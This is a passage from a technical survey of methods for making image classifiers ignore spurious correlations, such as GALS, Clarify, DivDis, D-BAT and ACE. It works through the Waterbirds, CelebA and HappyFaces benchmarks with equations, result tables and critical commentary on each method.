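The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The derivative in the second term measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The penalty gives a pixel with a map value of 0.1 a weight of 0.9, and one with a map value of 0.9 a weight of 0.1. Training therefore penalises the network for depending on regions that CLIP does not associate with the phrase. The classifier does not need CLIP after training.

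Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on the usual Waterbirds training set, where 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, and on a new version where all of them do (3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water). The table shows worst-group accuracy, and the last three rows are averages over ten runs.

| Method | 95% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 43.5% | 43.5% |
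| Linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings | 56.9% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| Attention learned without words | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

GALS gains only 3.5 points over ordinary training when the correlation is partial, and the standard deviation between runs is more than two points. When the correlation is complete, the gain is much larger and GALS does better than guessing, but it still misclassifies over 40% of its worst group.

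Petryk and colleagues also used the completely correlated images to train a background classifier. They replaced "bird" with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and relabelled the validation and test images by background. Worst-group accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training. The training images and their labels had not changed, so the words helped select the concept.

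The descriptions may not account for all of the improvement, though. Ordinary training used no descriptions, yet its accuracy averaged over the four groups was 69.8% on the bird task and 86.8% on the background task. A single network could not achieve both. In two of the four groups the bird and background conflict, so any answer is right for one task and wrong for the other, and the two averages can add up to at most 150%. These add up to 156.6%, so the ordinary networks in the two tests must have differed, probably because the researchers used the relabelled validation images to select them. According to the paper's appendix, the validation set contains 599 images in which bird and background conflict. A user with a dataset in which bird and background always matched would have no such images, and would find it hard to choose a good $\lambda$.

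GALS also helped when the spurious attributes were less obvious. On a dataset of five red meat dishes, the phrase "a photo of meat" raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. In a test of apparent gender, the phrase "a photo of a person" raised the share of women classified as women from 66.8% to 74.2% but lowered the share of men classified as men from 83.6% to 79.8%.

The method can only separate features that occupy different parts of a picture. Petryk and colleagues give classifying people by age, when age is correlated with race, as an example of where this is a problem. The colour and shape of a red cross would be equally hard to separate, because a map of the cross covers both.

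### Naming the spurious attribute in the loss

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP itself, continuing its training on new data but changing only the final layers that map each encoder's output into the shared space. Their method uses words for both the class and the spurious attribute.

The user first has to identify which spurious feature to name. An object detector marks objects in the training images, and the method compares CLIP's accuracy on images of a class with and without each object. CLIP was 45 points more accurate on can openers when the image also showed a can, and 18.5 points more accurate on erasers when it also showed a hand. A person then has to judge whether the object is spurious, because accuracy can also depend on a feature that belongs to the class, such as the yellow of a taxi.

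Fine-tuning uses CLIP's original loss, with prompts that contain the class name in place of captions. The method adds several terms that pull members of a group together and push different groups apart. For an embedding $a$, let $P$ be the other embeddings in its group and $Q$ the embeddings in different groups. Each added term has the form

$$\mathrm{CS} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{b \in P}\left[\log \frac{e^{a \cdot b/\tau}}{\sum_{b' \in P} e^{a \cdot b'/\tau} + \sum_{b' \in Q} e^{a \cdot b'/\tau}}\right],$$

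which is low when $a$ is much more similar to its own group than to the others. One term groups images by class and another does the same for prompts. A third separates the different backgrounds, using either images or prompts. The image version requires a background label for every training image, whereas the prompt version only requires words for the backgrounds.

The table shows the results on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for their benchmarks, uses group labels to concentrate training on the group with the highest loss. The overlap score compares how well CLIP's heat maps for the correct class and the strongest competing class cover the bird. A score of 0.5 means they cover it equally well.

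| Training | Worst group, ResNet-50 | Overlap, ResNet-50 | Worst group, ViT-L/14 | Overlap, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 0.48 | 34.0% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 54.4% | 0.14 | 58.1% | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 0.27 | 90.8% | 0.64 |
| CLIP's loss, class names only | 77.1% | 0.13 | 89.7% | 0.70 |
| Added terms, backgrounds in prompts | 77.5% | 0.50 | 89.7% | 0.71 |
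| Added terms, background labels on images | 77.5% | 0.59 | 90.5% | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning with class names alone produced almost all of the 23- and 32-point gains over the ordinary classification loss that Yang and colleagues emphasise. Naming the backgrounds in the prompts added at most 0.4 points. The extra terms had a clearer effect on ResNet-50's heat maps, raising the overlap score from 0.13 to 0.50, though this only restored it to about its level before fine-tuning. All the methods used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training, which requires group labels.

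The results for pacifiers are similar. Ordinary training on pacifiers and water bottles did as well on the worst group as training with the added terms, at 96.2%, but its heat maps covered the pacifier less well.

### Generating the missing images

If the training images contain no counterexamples, an image generator might supply them, but describing the missing picture in a prompt can fail. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) report in *ASPIRE* that Stable Diffusion mostly draws dogs when prompted for a dog sled, and often still does when the prompt includes "without a dog". The generator has learned the same correlation as the classifier. ASPIRE therefore edits real images first and uses language to decide what to remove.

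ASPIRE starts with a classifier trained in the usual way and a sample of the training images it gets right. A captioning model describes each image, for example as a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow. GPT-4 then lists the objects and background in the caption, except the class itself, and suggests a contrasting background such as desert. Image-editing tools remove one object at a time and fill in the gap, or replace the background. If the classifier gets an edited image wrong, ASPIRE records the removed object or background as a possible spurious attribute.

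For each class, ASPIRE keeps the three attributes it records most often. It adapts Stable Diffusion to the edited images that lack these attributes and generates new images in the same style. The classifier then trains again on the original and generated images.

The class name indicates which concept the user means. The editing test cannot separate core attributes from spurious ones, because removing the sled from a picture would probably cause an error too. ASPIRE leaves the sled alone because GPT-4 identifies it as the object named by "dog sled", and it treats the dogs as removable.

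Ghosh and colleagues obtained their largest gain on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious attributes. They made a test set with 25 images per class with the spurious attributes and 25 without. ASPIRE raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 12.6% to 50.1%. Two other methods, which added generated images without removing the spurious attributes, reached 10.7% and 23.3%. The gains were smaller on Waterbirds, from 74.4% to 78.7%, and on CelebA, from 43.4% to 50.5%.

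They also state that every image in the Hard ImageNet training set contains the spurious attributes, which would make this a success under complete correlation. However, Group DRO reached 65.6% on the same test without generated images, which is hard to explain if the training set had no counterexamples for it to emphasise. The correlation may therefore not have been quite complete.

Captions can also cause problems. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that generates training images directly from captions. Without a filter to select the captions, some images for a human-action dataset showed only the background.

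### Retraining the last layer on words

Sentences can also replace the missing images without a generator. Earlier research found that a network often learns the core attribute despite a spurious correlation, but its last layer relies too much on the spurious attribute. Retraining only that layer on a balanced set of images, in which every group is equally common, corrects much of the problem. Park, Jeong and Moon (2023), in *TLDR*, replace the balanced images with text.

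An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so TLDR has to convert CLIP's text embeddings into the classifier's own features. It fits a linear map from the CLIP embedding $x$ of each training image to the classifier's features for the same image, with weights $W$ and offset $b$. CLIP's text embeddings differ from those of matching images by a nearly constant vector $g$, known as the modality gap. A text embedding is therefore roughly $x - g$, and the map converts it to

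$$W^{\top}(x - g) + b = (W^{\top}x + b) - W^{\top}g.$$

The first part is what the map would produce for the matching image, and the second is an error. To remove the error, TLDR requires $W^{\top}g = 0$. If $\tilde W$ is the solution without this requirement, $X$ the matrix of image embeddings and $M = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the solution with it is

$$W = \tilde W - M g\,(g^{\top} M g)^{-1} g^{\top}\tilde W.$$

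Multiplying both sides by $g^{\top}$ gives $g^{\top}\tilde W - g^{\top}\tilde W = 0$, as required. Park and colleagues estimated $g$ from 1,000 captioned photographs, but ten photographs gave comparable results.

GPT-3.5 then writes up to 200 alternative words for each class and each background. TLDR discards any word whose embedding is closer to another category than to its own. It also discards a class word if the existing classifier assigns the converted embedding to the wrong class. TLDR represents a waterbird on land by averaging the embeddings of a waterbird word and a land word. The number of these combinations doesn't depend on how many photographs show a waterbird on land, so TLDR can train the last layer on equal numbers from every group.

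The table gives worst-group accuracy. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each correlated with a type of background.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 47.6% | 6.3% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced images | 92.5% | 86.6% | 22.4% |
| TLDR | 92.1% | 85.4% | 36.2% |

TLDR nearly matched the balanced images on the first two datasets and did better on the third. The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy, from 95.2% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 81.3% to 55.8% on SpuCoAnimals.

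Checking the generated words before training on them can greatly improve accuracy. In a separate experiment with a classifier built on CLIP's embeddings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 47.1% after training on all 800 words and 73.1% after training on only the 545 that passed the checks.

Park and colleagues also reduced the share of counterexamples in the data and found that TLDR's performance remained fairly stable. TLDR would probably have more difficulty with no counterexamples at all. The training images would then give the linear map little evidence about which of the classifier's features represent the bird and which represent the background, and the classifier might not have learned the bird at all.

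TLDR also requires the user to know which attribute is spurious. *MAVias* (2025) identifies such attributes automatically. A tagging model lists what is visible in the images, and a language model picks out the tags that are irrelevant to each class. The embeddings of those tags feed an extra branch, whose output is combined with the main classifier's during training. This presumably makes the irrelevant features less useful to the main classifier.

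*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) needs only the class names. It projects their text embeddings out of the image features, the reverse of projecting out the background. A classifier trained on what remains has to rely mainly on other features, so its behaviour helps to identify the images that break the correlation between those features and the class.

### Describing a trained classifier's mistakes

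Another way to discover a spurious attribute is to look at the pictures a trained classifier gets wrong. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a web interface for this purpose. (Its first author, Yoonho Lee, is also the first author of *Diversify and Disambiguate*.)

The interface shows validation images from one class at a time, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the mistakes on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." CLIP then measures the similarity between each image and the phrase, and a threshold divides the images into those that match and those that don't. The user sees both sets, along with a score for how well the phrase predicts the mistakes. If $a$ is the accuracy of the best threshold at separating mistakes from correct answers, with both counting equally, the score is

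$$2\,(a - 0.5).$$

An uninformative phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A low score may mean that the phrase describes the wrong thing, or that it describes something CLIP does not recognise. The user can inspect the two sets of images to see which is the case, then try again.

Clarify then applies the phrase to the training images. For a class $c$, phrase $T$ and threshold $\tau$, it divides the images $x_i$ with label $c$ into two parts:

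$$D_{>} = \{(x_i, y_i) \mid \mathrm{sim}(x_i, T) > \tau\}, \qquad D_{\le} = \{(x_i, y_i) \mid \mathrm{sim}(x_i, T) \le \tau\}.$$

Retraining changes only the last layer of the classifier and minimises the larger of the two average losses:

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\le})\big).$$

Suppose that "forest" perfectly separates the 56 waterbirds on land from the 1,057 on water, and that the average loss is 2.0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The average over all waterbirds is only 0.20, so ordinary training does little to improve on the 56. Clarify instead minimizes the higher of the two losses, so it concentrates on the 56 until their loss is no longer the higher one. "Water" could produce the same division with the two groups swapped, so the phrase doesn't have to describe the images the classifier gets wrong.

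### The study of 26 non-experts

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online. All were native English speakers with some programming experience, but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. After a short tutorial, each person described mistakes in the class with the highest error rate in Waterbirds and in CelebA. They took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average.

For Waterbirds, the phrases included "forest", "sandy beaches", "extended wings" and "been generated by ai". For CelebA, they included "men", "bleach blonds" and "sunglasses". Some people simply named the subject, such as "birds" or "hair".

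The table shows the results for classifiers built on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. The average over users takes the best phrase from each person.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Clarify, average over users | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
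| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO with full group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On Waterbirds, the best of 26 users slightly outperformed Group DRO, a method that needs a background label for every training image, but the average user was more than 11 points behind it. Even that average is optimistic, because the researchers chose each person's best phrase by the worst-group accuracy of the retrained classifier, which someone without group labels could not measure. The standard deviation between users was 9.0 points, so some of them probably did no better than ordinary training.

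The evidence from CelebA is stronger, because the gain was over 50 points and results varied much less between users. Weighting the two hair classes equally, without any phrase, already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%, but Clarify did much better. Participants also noticed that the classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which the benchmark's four groups do not distinguish.

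How much a phrase adds also depends on the encoder. With ViT-L/14, Lee and colleagues report that Clarify reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 45.2% for RoboShot, which uses no labelled images. Ordinary training on the same embeddings reached 79.5%, so nearly all of Clarify's advantage over RoboShot came from the labels. The phrase added much more on CelebA, where ordinary training scored 25.7% and Clarify 88.8%.

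### Finding new mistakes in ImageNet

Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves to look for unknown spurious attributes in ImageNet. Software first narrowed the thousand classes to 100 and suggested ten keywords for each, taken from automatic captions. The researchers then found 31 classes with a consistent pattern of mistakes. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but failed on all the sliding doors on cars.

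Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on the harder part of each class from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The researchers chose the phrases by looking at validation images that the original classifier got wrong, then measured the improvement on the same set, so a different classifier might have done somewhat better on those images by chance. The original classifier's weaknesses do seem to be real, because they also appeared in a second set of ImageNet test images.

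Some of the phrases, such as "tea cup" for "cup" and "black minivan" for "minivan", describe a variety of the class rather than a spurious attribute. These phrases help the classifier cover more of the concept, but they do not identify anything it should ignore.

### Can software write the descriptions?

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, does a similar job without a person. It captions the images that a classifier gets wrong and extracts common keywords. For each keyword $k$, it compares the average similarity to the wrongly and correctly classified images of the class:

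$$s(k) = \mathrm{sim}(k, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(k, D_{\text{correct}}).$$

For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored high and "species" scored close to zero. The method also found the keyword "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees, and "cave" for wardrobes photographed in low-income countries. CLIP can then use the keywords as prompts to assign each training image to a group, so methods such as Group DRO can run without hand-made group labels.

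Lee and colleagues compared the top keyword for each of their ImageNet classes with their own phrase. Images that matched the keywords were easier to classify, with an initial accuracy of 45.2%, compared with 21.1% for images that matched the phrases. Retraining with the keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the keyword images, to 44.3%. Many keywords were closely related to the class name, such as "goat" for "bighorn", and others applied to only one or two images. The comparison favours Clarify because it covers only classes for which the researchers had already found a good phrase. Their procedure also used automatic keywords for suggestions, so the two approaches may work best together.

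### Is it easier to describe a mistake than a concept?

Lee and colleagues argue that describing a classifier's mistakes is easier than defining the concept it should learn. People recognise a bird without being able to state a rule for recognising one, so a full definition would be hard to write, while a mistake is often obvious from a few pictures. Describing mistakes should also scale better, because a classifier that mostly works has only a few failures to correct.

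The Clarify study shows that many people can describe mistakes quickly, but it had no comparison group that described the concept instead. A description of the concept can be useful without being a full definition. GALS needed only the phrase "a photo of a bird", and the labels supplied the details. Some participants in the Clarify study found it hard to know what kind of answer to give, and some noticed only large, conspicuous objects. Mistakes that take specialist knowledge to recognise would be even harder to describe.

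Clarify also relies on class labels, not just the phrase. A waterbird in a forest appears among the mistakes only because someone has labelled it "waterbird", and that label already shows that the bird matters more than the background. The phrase then helps find similar images in the training set, so a few words can replace thousands of group labels. If every waterbird were on water in both the training and validation images, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes for a user to describe. The user would then have to say in advance what the labels were supposed to mean, as GALS requires.

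## Can a description choose among several classifiers that fit the same data?

When bird and background are completely correlated in the labelled images, another approach is to learn a bird classifier and a background classifier from the same labels and choose between them afterwards. This requires a second, unlabelled set of images in which bird and background don't always match. The choice could then be based on a few labels, a person's judgement or, in principle, a description.

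### Training heads that disagree

DivDis, the method Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, uses one neural network with several heads. Each head is an output layer that acts as a separate classifier, and the heads share the rest of the network. The first stage trains every head to fit the labelled images and encourages the heads to make different predictions on the unlabelled ones. In the second stage, the user keeps one head and discards the others.

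Rewarding disagreement alone is not enough. If one head classifies by the background, a second head could give the same outputs on the labelled images and the opposite outputs on all the new ones. The two would disagree completely, but neither would have learned anything about birds.

DivDis therefore trains the heads to be statistically independent, so that one head's output on a new image gives no information about the other's. The measure of dependence is mutual information. Let $p_{ij}(a,b)$ be the share of new images to which heads $i$ and $j$ assign classes $a$ and $b$, and let $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ be the shares for each head separately. Then

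$$I(f_i,f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

The full loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i,f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, p\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled images. The last term is a regulariser that compares how often a head outputs each class with an expected distribution $p$, such as the proportion of each class in the labelled data.

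The table shows the effects of the two added terms when the first head classifies by bird and all four combinations of bird and background are equally common among the new images.

| Second head's output on new images | Differs from bird head | Mutual information | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the bird head | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Opposite of the bird head | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always "landbird" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
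| Follows the background | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information penalises a head whose labels are the exact opposite of another head's as heavily as one that copies them. The regulariser penalises a head that gives every new image the same label, since that head would otherwise easily achieve independence. But a head that fitted the labelled images and labelled the new ones at random would score zero on both terms. The loss therefore rules out some useless heads but does not guarantee that the rest correspond to anything a person would recognise.

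In practice, DivDis does often find the intended concept. These are the results on Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background always match in the labelled images:

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis without the regulariser | 87.2% | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Ordinary training and Group DRO had no access to the unlabelled images, so it is more informative to compare DivDis with two independently trained networks, from which the researchers chose the better one in the same way. The chosen network reached only 36.0% on the worst group, so most of DivDis's gain comes from training the heads to differ.

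The results on other data are less uniform. Lee and colleagues made four datasets from CelebA, each with a different pair of completely correlated attributes. DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 23.0% to 73.5% when heavy makeup always went with big lips, but lowered it from 71.9% to 67.1% when wavy hair always went with high cheekbones.

The DivDis paper also reports results on the chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. It measures the probability that a classifier gives an image with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without. DivDis raised this probability from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain. It was 0.902 for patients with one, so the classifier was still much better at recognising a collapsed lung in patients who had already been treated.

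### How a person chooses the head

With two classes, exactly one of two heads is right on any image where they disagree. DivDis uses this to reduce the number of labels it needs. It ranks the new images by how much the heads' outputs differ and asks a person to label the top few. If the intended head is right on 90% of the images where the heads disagree, labelling one randomly chosen image from that group would identify the intended head with 90% probability.

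Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments. One label was enough to find the better head on images that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle. On Waterbirds-CC and a version of CelebA, DivDis with four labels outperformed two other methods that used 128 labels for further training.

Labelling randomly selected images also works but takes more labels. Let $N$ be the number of heads and $\Delta$ the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. The number of random labels that suffices to find the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

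$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

If two heads differ in accuracy by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough to pick the more accurate one with at least 95% probability. If they differ by 25 points, it takes 141 labels. The formula assumes the worst case, so fewer labels will often be enough.

The user can also choose a head without labelling new images, by looking at heat maps of the image regions that influence each one. For the digit-and-vehicle images, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle matters can choose after seeing one labelled image. Lee and colleagues suggest automating this by comparing the maps with existing outlines of the objects. DivDis uses labels or heat maps to choose a head, and does not use text.

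In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman let a person choose between classifiers by looking at images, without a description. They recreated an apocryphal story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned the weather instead. Their training set had tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these images learned to use brightness, and their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. The two unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly were enough to show a person which one detected tanks.

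### How often the concepts come apart

All these methods depend on how often the candidate concepts disagree on the new images. Daniels and colleagues call this share the mix rate. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ and new images from a distribution $p_T$, it is

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big].$$

If 10 of 100 new pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, the mix rate is 10%.

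DivDis works best when the concepts are independent. If each class and each background makes up half of the new images, independent concepts have a mix rate of 50%. If only 10% of the images show waterbirds and 10% show water, the rate is 18%, because two independent features that are both rare seldom disagree. Daniels and colleagues list a mix rate of 50% for Waterbirds-CC. Its bird and background are independent at that rate, so the benchmark on which DivDis does so well is one that suits it.

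D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, works best at a mix rate of 100%. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on new images. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "waterbird", the penalty for an unlabelled image is

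$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

Suppose the first network gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a waterbird. The penalty is 1.71 if the second network also gives 90%, and 0.20 if it gives 10%. The penalty for agreeing applies to every new image, including waterbirds on water, where a bird classifier and a background classifier should agree.

Training the heads to disagree more often than the two concepts do forces errors. Suppose the concepts disagree on a share $r$ of the new images and the heads disagree on a larger share $d$. For each extra disagreement, at least one head must depart from its concept, so the heads' error rates add up to at least $d - r$. At a mix rate of 10% with balanced classes, fully independent heads disagree on 50% of the images, so their average error is at least 20%. If they disagree on every image, their average error is at least 45%.

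Real training balances disagreement against the other terms, so the errors need not be this large. Pagliardini and colleagues got good results with D-BAT at mix rates well below 100%. In one test, the training images paired a digit with a piece of clothing, and the digit varied freely in the unlabelled images. D-BAT raised accuracy on the clothing from 52.9% to 94.8%. Daniels and colleagues point out that Pagliardini's team gave the disagreement term a very small weight, and expect the best weight to depend on the mix rate.

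The new, unlabelled images can help even if they don't show the classes of interest. For digits paired with cars or trucks, D-BAT reached 73.3% when the new images also contained cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other objects, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that new images can create another shortcut if they are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones. The second network can then learn to reverse its output on the new images without using a different feature.

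### Disagreeing on only some images

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already disagree most. The user sets a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. For $N$ new images and two heads, ACE usually selects $k = N\bar r/2$ images for each direction of disagreement. With 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", let $T_{10}$ be the $k$ images with the highest probability that head 1 outputs "waterbird" and head 2 outputs "landbird", and let $T_{01}$ be the same for the reverse. Leaving out adjustable weights, the loss on the new images is

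$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \log\big[p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x))\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \log\big[(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big].$$

The table gives invented outputs for four new images early in training.

| Image | Head 1, "waterbird" | Head 2, "waterbird" | Probability of waterbird, landbird | Probability of landbird, waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
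| Landbird on water | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | **0.36** |
| Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Landbird on land | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

With $k = 1$, ACE selects the two images in bold. For the waterbird on land, training moves head 1 towards "waterbird" and head 2 towards "landbird", and it does the opposite for the landbird on water. This makes head 1 more of a bird classifier and head 2 more of a background classifier. Images where the concepts agree do not affect this part of the loss. ACE starts with a lower bound of zero and raises it gradually, because the heads may not differ meaningfully at first.

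Daniels and colleagues prove that a pair of perfect classifiers minimises each method's disagreement term under these conditions:

| Method | Disagreement on new images | Mix rate required |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Outputs are independent | The rate at which the concepts are independent |
| D-BAT | Opposite outputs on every image | 100% |
| ACE | Opposite outputs on selected images | At least the lower bound, in each direction |

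These are conditions for the right answer to have the lowest possible loss. They do not guarantee that training will find it.

Tests on six completely correlated datasets mostly fitted the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse away from those rates. ACE with a lower bound of 10% was the best method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above but did badly below that. ACE therefore replaces a fixed assumption about the mix rate with an adjustable one, but a poor setting still lowers accuracy.

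The right lower bound on the mix rate is hard to know without labels. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with many lower bounds and looking for where the loss on held-out images gets worse, since a bound above the true mix rate forces some false disagreements. The signal was strong on artificial images and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA. But they used the true mix rates and test results to choose how much worse the loss had to get, so this threshold may not work as well on new data.

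They also ran the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds data, where 5% of the training images break the correlation:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

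ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group was small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for DivDis was 8.1 points). ACE was clearly better at producing a usable background classifier, which matters if the user might want either concept.

Lee and colleagues report 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis on the same benchmark, but they chose the settings using labelled images from the new distribution, and Daniels and colleagues did not. The two papers also disagree about whether the settings can be chosen using the original labelled images. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on those images was correlated with worst-group accuracy. Daniels and colleagues argue that this correlation should disappear under complete correlation, when a background classifier is already perfectly accurate on the original images, and they found almost no relationship between the two accuracies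 for DivDis.

### HappyFaces

Aligned AI released the HappyFaces benchmark in 2022 to measure how well a method can separate two completely correlated concepts. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". An expression classifier and a word classifier therefore fit the labels equally well. The unlabelled images include smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY".

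A method has to produce both classifiers, because neither concept is the official answer. The test scores them on images in which all four combinations of expression and word are equally common. Afterwards, a person could choose between the classifiers by labelling one image that shows a smiling face and the word "SAD". The label "sad" would select the word classifier, and "happy" would select the expression classifier.

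Methods score better on the benchmark if they need fewer conflicting images. One measure is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. The other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1. The best results at release were an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903 over the whole range.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method can reach 0.75 by mostly random behaviour, as Aligned AI notes. For example, two heads that both classified by the word would be 100% accurate on the word and 50% accurate on the expression, an average of 75%. The company compared DivDis with two methods of its own but did not say which method achieved the best scores. No scores seem to have been published since then, and HappyFaces is not among the datasets in the 2025 paper on ACE.

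### When none of the heads is right

Choosing well among the heads only helps if at least one has learned the intended concept. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether this happens with DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They assumed that the user would always choose the best head, then measured how good that head was.

They confirmed that both methods are sensitive to the mix rate. On the digit-and-vehicle images, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the rate moved away from each method's ideal, and adjusting the weight of the disagreement term did not make up the loss. They also analysed a simple case in which each image is a point in a square and the classifiers are straight lines. At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT finds the intended line, while a version of DivDis finds a diagonal line that mixes the two features. DivDis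 finds the intended line when the rate is 50%, but D-BAT then reverses the spurious classifier.

The choice of network mattered about as much. On Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well. The best network for D-BAT can also depend on the unlabelled images. In an experiment with specially constructed data, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With different unlabelled images but the same training data, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

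Benoit and colleagues found no clear gain from using more than two heads, although extra heads might be expected to make a match with the intended concept more likely. On Waterbirds-CC, they tested two to five heads with each method's second-best network. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% every time, while DivDis's varied between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

They also prove that disagreement alone cannot guarantee a good head. For $n$ new images, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the training data and disagree pairwise on at least half of the new images, yet are each at most 50% accurate. With four images, for example, six classifiers can each get a different pair of images right, and a seventh can get all four wrong. Any two of these seven disagree on at least two images. In practice, the heads are useful because neural networks tend to learn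 some features more readily than others.

Extra heads may still help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues tested images made of four small pictures, all of which matched the label in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best head's accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on the hardest pictures, which showed vehicles and similar objects, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above guessing. If the user wanted to classify by those pictures, no description could have selected a good head.

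### Letting a description choose

No published experiment seems to have used a description to choose among heads like these, though the idea is simple enough that someone may have tried it. The user would write class prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". A vision-language model would classify the new images that two heads label differently, and the user would keep the head whose labels matched the model's more often.

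The attraction is that the model would not need to be very accurate. As an illustration, suppose one head classifies perfectly by bird and the other perfectly by background. Let $q$ be the probability that the vision-language model is right about the bird on an image where they disagree. If its errors are independent, the probability of choosing the bird head from an odd number $n$ of images is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

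| Model's accuracy on these images | 1 image | 11 images | 101 images | 1,001 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
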